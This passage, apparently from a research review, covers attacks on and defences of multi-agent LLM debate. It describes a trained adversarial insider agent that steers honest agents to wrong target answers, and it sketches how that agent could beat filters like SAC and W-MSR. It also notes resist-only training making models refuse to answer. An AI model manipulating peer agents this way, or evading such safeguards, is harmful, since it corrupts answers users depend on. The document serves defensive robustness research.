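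The comparison favours SAC over CP-WBFT because the adversaries attached a false confidence to their answers, and CP-WBFT relies on confidence while SAC ignores it. The adversaries replayed these answers from a weak model and did not adapt their arguments to the honest agents. Lee and colleagues list testing only this type of adversary as a limitation. They also warn that an overconfident agent may discard its neighbours' correct answers and stay wrong.

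### Taking the median of several judges

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) separate answering from judging. In their system, DecentLLMs, workers answer a question without communicating. Evaluators then score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency. The system combines the evaluators' scores and returns the highest-scoring answer.

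A dishonest evaluator could give its ally full marks and everyone else zero. To limit the effect, DecentLLMs uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' sets of scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. For scores of 80, 85, 90, 95 and 0, the average is 70 but the median is 85. The method works as long as most evaluators are honest.

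In a published example with eight honest evaluators, the system used the geometric median of the scores and chose a correct answer until a seventh dishonest evaluator joined. A plain average would have tolerated five dishonest evaluators, only one fewer than the median. The honest evaluators gave the winning answer 710 points in total and the dishonest worker's answer 181. Each dishonest evaluator would add 100 points to the dishonest worker's total and none to the winning answer's.

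The margin was large because the dishonest answers were crude. Jo and Park made them by inserting advertisements into ordinary responses and altering numbers at random. If a plausible wrong answer got 560 points from the honest evaluators, just two dishonest evaluators would be enough for it to beat the winner on a plain average. The median would then matter much more, but it can't correct the scores of honest evaluators fooled by the answer. In the same example, one honest worker's wrong answer got a combined score of 83.0, while another worker's correct answer got 55.6.

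DecentLLMs answered 71% of 100 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 64% and 50% for two methods in which the agents vote on a leader's proposal. But Jo and Park did not run those two methods. They assumed that the leader's answer always holds a certain middling rank among the workers' answers, and this rank largely determines how well each method does.

### The same filters against a trained insider

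Ju and colleagues tested versions of W-MSR, SAC and CP-WBFT against their trained insider. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy on 400 MMLU-Pro questions, and the last column shows how much of the 43.5-point loss each filter recovered.

| Defence | No attack | With the insider | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% | – |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% | 48% |
| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% | 26% |
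| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% | 16% |

All three filters barely lowered accuracy when there was no attack, but under attack even the best recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. SAC had kept strong agents close to their starting accuracy in the tests by Lee and colleagues, but here the honest agents using SAC finished more than 31 points lower with an attack than without one.

The main difference is probably the adversary. The insider had learned which arguments persuade these particular honest agents, and SAC discards a message only if it scores below the reader's own response. The filter therefore removes the insider's argument for agents that already doubt it but keeps it for those that find it convincing, which most need protection. Ju and colleagues' set-up also differed in letting each agent discard only one message, compared with up to three in the earlier tests, and in limiting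 honest replies to a few sentences.

CP-WBFT was more likely to work here than in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Ju and colleagues read each agent's confidence from the probability it gave its chosen option, so the insider couldn't just claim to be certain. They also forced the insider to answer with its target, which usually left it with low confidence in that answer. But an honest agent filtered out only peers less confident than itself. An unsure agent would still read the insider's messages, and unsure agents are the most likely to change their answers. A peer that switched could also repeat the target with genuine confidence.

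W-MSR may have done best because its rule counts how many agents support an answer, regardless of how convincing their messages seem. It hides the insider's messages as long as the honest agents agree on the correct answer. It should help less on questions where they disagree from the start.

In the position game, the defenses' effect also depended heavily on the adversary's skill. W-MSR raised the honest agents' rate of agreement from 30.4% to 66.1% against an adversary that chose positions at random, but only from 14.0% to 23.3% against the trained insider. CP-WBFT raised agreement from 45.8% to 71.5% when there was no attack, but left it at 13.8% with the insider. SAC lowered agreement to 25.1% even when every agent was honest, and to 13.7% with the insider.

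These figures may overstate how well the filters work, because Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider against them. An insider that knew about SAC could choose arguments that score well with the reader. Against W-MSR, it could try to persuade one peer first to gain a second supporter. Training the honest agents on examples of the attack recovered far more of the loss than any filter did.

### Changing the debate

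Other proposals change what agents remember or how the panel reaches its answer. With memory masking, presented at ICLR 2026, agents review the previous round's messages and hide those they consider wrong, so that mistakes don't stay in their context for the rest of the debate. But as in SAC, the agents themselves judge which messages are wrong, so a convincing false argument would probably survive.

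*Free-MAD* (2025) drops the requirement that agents reach a consensus. It encourages them to resist conformity and chooses the answer by scoring the whole debate, including how the agents changed their minds. If every honest agent begins with the correct answer, those first answers still count after some agents have switched, whereas a vote on the last round alone would ignore them. The level of protection depends on the scoring rule, since one that rewards changes of answer as corrections could also reward a successful attack. Ju and colleagues tested neither memory masking nor Free-MAD.

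The simplest change is to have the agents answer independently and vote without debating. An adversary then cannot persuade the others, and a single adversary can change the result only when the honest votes are close. Its vote also does less damage as the panel grows. If nine agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, replacing one with an agent that always votes wrong lowers the majority's accuracy from 98.0% to 94.4%.

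In the HMMT-25 test, a majority vote on the agents' first answers would have been right on every question, compared with 93.3% of questions after six rounds with SAC. Four of the seven agents were honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and all four began with the correct answer to every question. SAC also needs n(1 + 2T) language model calls per question, where n is the number of agents and T is the number of rounds. For this panel, that is 91 calls, compared with 7 for a vote on the first answers.

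Agents that skip the debate can't correct one another. When the Llama-3.1-70B agents that Nilayam and colleagues tested debated with a capable outsider, their accuracy rose 27.3 points if the outsider was honest and fell 21.9 points if it was hostile. Debate therefore improves their accuracy on average as long as the outsider is hostile less than about 55% of the time.

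## Training agents to resist persuasion and still accept correction

An honest agent that never changes its answer cannot be steered, but it also gains nothing from debate. A panel of such agents could skip the debate and vote on its first answers. A useful agent should give up a wrong answer when a peer argues for the right one, but still keep a right answer when a peer argues against it.

Models that haven't been trained for it tend to be bad at resisting persuasion while still accepting correction. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that when peers unanimously backed a wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6%. Unanimous support for the right answer had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. The questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which may limit how much any peer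 can help.

Instructions alone may not teach a model to accept right answers from its peers and reject wrong ones. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong (resistance) and how often it accepts a right answer from peers after making a mistake (receptivity). If a model has only its own answer and its peers' answers to judge by, it can favor its own more, but it then rejects both right and wrong peers. Several groups have therefore tried to train models for both abilities.

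### Persuasion-Balanced Training

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced the first method for training agents to resist persuasion and still accept correction. Its main idea is to train on examples of both good and bad advice. The models are now old, but later work has kept this idea.

1. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answer a trivia question separately. If one read the other's answer first, it would usually adopt it, and there would be nothing to discuss.
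2. The models then take turns, and each writes several alternative replies per turn. A persuader argues from logic, emotion or credibility. A listener writes one reply under instructions to agree and another under instructions to resist.
3. Each reply starts its own branch, so the discussion grows into a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
4. The program scores each reply, compares alternative replies to the same message and pairs a better one with a worse one. It discards pairs that give the same answer in different words.
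5. Pairs that reward resistance are more common, so the researchers drop some to balance the two kinds.
6. They fine-tune a model on the better replies, then use DPO to make it prefer the better reply in each pair.

The score of a reply y is

s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s over the replies that directly follow y,

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if not. In one example, the question is which singer is the only one to have recorded three James Bond themes. One model has correctly answered Shirley Bassey, and the other suggests Paul McCartney. If the first model insists on Bassey, it earns one point for that reply and two more because two of the three replies that follow are right. If it gives in, the branch ends with a score of 0.

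The sum works less well when the listener starts out wrong. If the listener accepts the right answer, the branch ends with a score of 1. If it rejects the answer, its reply scores 0, but the branch can gain a point for every right reply the persuader then makes. As written, the score could therefore favour rejecting a valid correction, which may be one reason resistance pairs were more common before the researchers balanced them.

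The next table shows the share of held-out trivia dialogues in which Llama-3.1-70B gave the right answer after receiving advice. In half of the dialogues it had a right answer and received wrong advice, and in the other half it had a wrong answer and received right advice.

| Training | Right start, wrong advice | Wrong start, right advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
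| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced training made the larger model better at both resisting persuasion and accepting correction, even though the training dialogues came from much smaller models. When trained only to resist, it accepted almost no corrections and was no better at keeping right answers, partly because it learned to refuse to answer in some runs. Resist-only training made the two smaller models more resistant, but they accepted only about a fifth of corrections. Balanced training roughly doubled their resistance, though Mistral-7B accepted somewhat fewer corrections than before (59.2%, down from 65.6%).

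### A strong model paired with a weak one

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then paired the 70B model with an untrained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 trivia questions. Both models answered alone before the discussion, so the one that answered first was also the first to respond to its partner's answer. The table gives the pair's average accuracy after discussion, calculated from the published results.

| Training of the 70B model | 8B model answers first | 70B model answers first |
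|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 68.7% |
| Accepting only | 71.7% | 66.0% |
| Resisting only | 53.1% | 50.9% |
| Balanced | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Without training, the pair lost about six points when the strong model was the first to face its partner's objections. (The paper's introduction gives a drop of 8.7 points, which does not match these results.) Balanced training cut the loss to about two points. It hardly helped when the weak model went first, so most of its benefit came from keeping the weak model from lowering the strong one's performance.

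The same pattern appeared on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of commonsense reasoning. Untrained pairs scored 78.5% in the better order and 73.2% in the worse one, compared with 77.7% and 78.5% after balanced training. Neither model in these pairs was an adversary, and the weak model's wrong answers were ordinary mistakes that it had no instructions to hold on to.

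### How the trained model decides

To find out when a model trained this way changes its answer, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the decisions of the trained Llama-3.1-8B. It predicted 96.4% of them correctly. Only two factors were significant, the probability Llama assigned to its own answer and the probability it assigned to the alternative. Those two alone predicted 95.9% of the decisions correctly. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference.

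This should help against an adversary that relies on sounding sure, but less against one that argues for an answer the honest agents already find plausible. According to Estornell and Liu's analysis, such an answer is also the adversary's best target.

Results on misinformation fit this explanation. An opponent that argued repeatedly for false claims misled the 70B model on 60.8% of questions before balanced training and 22.7% after it. But on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, balanced training made both smaller models easier to mislead. The rate rose from 31.1% to 55.2% for Mistral-7B and from 32.8% to 44.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, although the second increase is uncertain because results varied widely between training runs.

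### Later tests of balanced training

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, applied more sustained pressure. A model first answered a multiple-choice question from either MMLU-Pro or SALAD-Bench, which tests whether models pick the safe option. It then received three messages in a row, which were misleading if its answer was right and corrective if it was wrong. Both kinds of message began by asserting that another option was correct, so the model could tell little from the wording about which kind it had received.

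One study compared two kinds of DPO training on Llama-3.1-8B. The first used only examples of resisting persuasion, and the second also rewarded accepting corrections. The study also tested an instruction to weigh evidence carefully, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by incorrect information.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro, right answers given up | MMLU-Pro, wrong answers corrected | SALAD-Bench, right answers given up | SALAD-Bench, wrong answers corrected |
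|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Cautious instruction | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resisting only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Balanced | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Untrained Llama accepted almost anything it was told on MMLU-Pro. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measures selectivity by subtracting the share of right answers given up from the share of wrong answers corrected. Balanced training raised Llama's score on MMLU-Pro from 2 points to 16, while GPT-4o scored 34 with no special training. On SALAD-Bench, balanced training raised Llama's score from −23 to 56.

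The difference between the two question sets probably reflects the model's knowledge of each subject. Llama-3.1-8B initially got 72% of the safety questions right but only 37% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Preference training can teach a model to use its own knowledge before changing its answer, but this helps little when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The cautious instruction also improved both abilities on the safety questions, so instructions may sometimes make a model more selective on subjects where its knowledge is strong.

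Tan and colleagues favour the balanced model, but a developer interested only in accuracy might not. If the models received misleading advice after every right answer and corrective advice after every wrong one, the balanced model would end with 66% of MMLU-Pro questions right, compared with 43% for the resist-only model. On SALAD-Bench, the resist-only model would end with 90% right, compared with 84% for the balanced model, because after training it already got 90% right before any advice and had little to correct.

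Other work lets the model consider more than a peer's current message. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) tries fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on examples that include each peer's earlier answers. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model which peers are reliable. An adversary could presumably exploit this by first building a good record, as it did with trust scores.

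### Adversarial training against the insider

Ju and colleagues used their trained insider to make the honest agents more resistant to its attacks. They ran an earlier version of the insider against the panel on the training questions and saved what each honest agent had read before each reply. For each saved input, they looked up the answer the same agent gave in the same round of a debate on the same question without an attack.

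The honest agents' model then wrote four new replies to the attacked situation, plus eight more if none of the four matched the attack-free answer. The researchers labelled matching replies "consistent" and all others "swayed". Whenever a situation produced both kinds, they paired one of each, which gave 6,296 pairs. They used 5,652 of these to train the model with DPO to prefer the consistent reply.

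| Honest agents | No attack | Final insider | P-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.9% | 25.4% | 42.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 71.3% | 68.8% | 68.1% |

Training reduced the insider's effect from 43.5 points to 2.5, far more than any message filter in the same test did. The trained agents also resisted P-RL, an earlier persuader that was not part of their training and writes differently, so they had not merely learned to recognise the insider's wording.

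### Consistent is not the same as correct

The training never uses the correct answer. Ju and colleagues present this as an advantage because a developer needs only recorded debates. It also means the label can reward a wrong answer. Suppose B is correct and the insider argues for D. If the agent answered B in the attack-free debate, training favours B over D. If it answered C, training favours C over D but also C over B, so an agent that reached the correct answer during the attack would count as swayed.

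This may happen fairly often. Without an attack, the honest agents' final answers to the test questions were wrong 31% of the time, and the training questions came from the same benchmark.

The method is still better than training an agent to repeat its first answer. If honest peers corrected the agent in round two of the attack-free debate, the corrected answer becomes the label for round two. Some training pairs therefore reward an agent for following its honest peers while the insider argues against them. Ju and colleagues don't report how many such pairs there are.

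Random variation also affects the labels. An untrained agent that answered the same first-round question twice gave the same answer only 58.4% of the time, even with no messages to sway it. If the training includes first-round replies, as the description implies, some "swayed" replies are just different guesses. On average, training on such pairs would make the model more likely to give the answer it already gives most often, which could partly explain why accuracy without an attack rose by 2.4 points.

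The appendix offers that attack-free accuracy as evidence that the training did no harm. It is weak evidence about correction, because

final accuracy = starting accuracy + wrong answers corrected − right answers lost,

with each term as a share of all answers. An agent could start with 65% right, correct 9% and lose 3%, for a final accuracy of 71%. Another could start with 71% right and never change an answer. Ju and colleagues don't report the trained agents' starting accuracy or how many wrong answers their peers corrected, so their results fit either agent.

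In both attacks, the agent in the fourth seat was also always wrong, so honest agents might have learned to reject any peer that argues persistently against the rest. A direct check would be to put a strong honest agent in that seat, such as the outsider in the tests by Nilayam and colleagues. If adversarially trained agents gained much less from the outsider than untrained ones did, the training would have removed much of the value of debate for them.

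### An attacker that has not caught up

Ju and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain the insider against the hardened agents. The insider was a later version than the one used in training, so the agents were not entirely familiar with it. But it still chose its messages with a world model that imitated the agents before they were hardened. The defence may have succeeded partly because it made that model out of date.

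Ju and colleagues estimate that preparing an insider for the original panel takes only a few thousand recorded and live debates. If similar numbers are enough for the hardened panel, an attacker with access to its transcripts could retrain the insider against it. The 68.8% result therefore shows how well the trained agents resist an attacker that prepared for the original panel. A harder test would retrain the insider, then the honest agents, and repeat until neither side gains much.

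### What a fair test would measure

A test of both abilities needs four combinations of starting answer and advice.

| | Advice for the right answer | Advice for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts right | Share that keep the right answer | Share that keep the right answer, and share that move to the advised one |
| Agent starts wrong | Share that adopt the right answer | Share that move to the advised answer, stay put or find the right one |

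The adversarial training results mainly concern the upper right cell. Persuasion-Balanced Training and the tests by Tan and colleagues also cover the lower left. The upper left cell is a useful check because an agent trained to disagree might reject even a peer that supports it.

The lower right cell matters for steering because an agent that moves from one wrong answer to the adversary's target has been steered, even though its accuracy stays the same. Switching between wrong answers isn't rare. Of 487 cases in which Hao and colleagues found that agents adopted a peer's answer only after reading its full reasoning, 146 were corrections, 166 were new errors, and 175 were switches from one wrong answer to another.

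The right and wrong advice should match in length, tone and number of supporters, or the agent could pass by relying on those cues. Each agent should also reconsider its answer alone, because agents often change their answers without any peer input. The test could assign starting answers, as Hao and colleagues did in one experiment, so that the same questions are tested with both right and wrong starting answers.

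How much weight each ability deserves depends on the panel. Let p be the share of agents that start right, h the chance that such an agent receives wrong advice, and g the chance that an agent that starts wrong receives right advice. If agents give up a share a of the right answers under wrong advice and correct a share c of the wrong ones under right advice, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × g × c − p × h × a.

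Going by the MMLU-Pro results from Tan and colleagues, when 37% of agents start with the right answer, the balanced model gains more than the resist-only one unless h is more than about 1.9 times g. When 69% start with the right answer, close to the final accuracy of the untrained panel that Ju and colleagues attacked, the resist-only model does better once h exceeds about half of g. These rates come from a single small model, but they show why a panel that is usually right and often attacked may do better with resist-only agents, while one that is usually wrong needs agents that accept correction.
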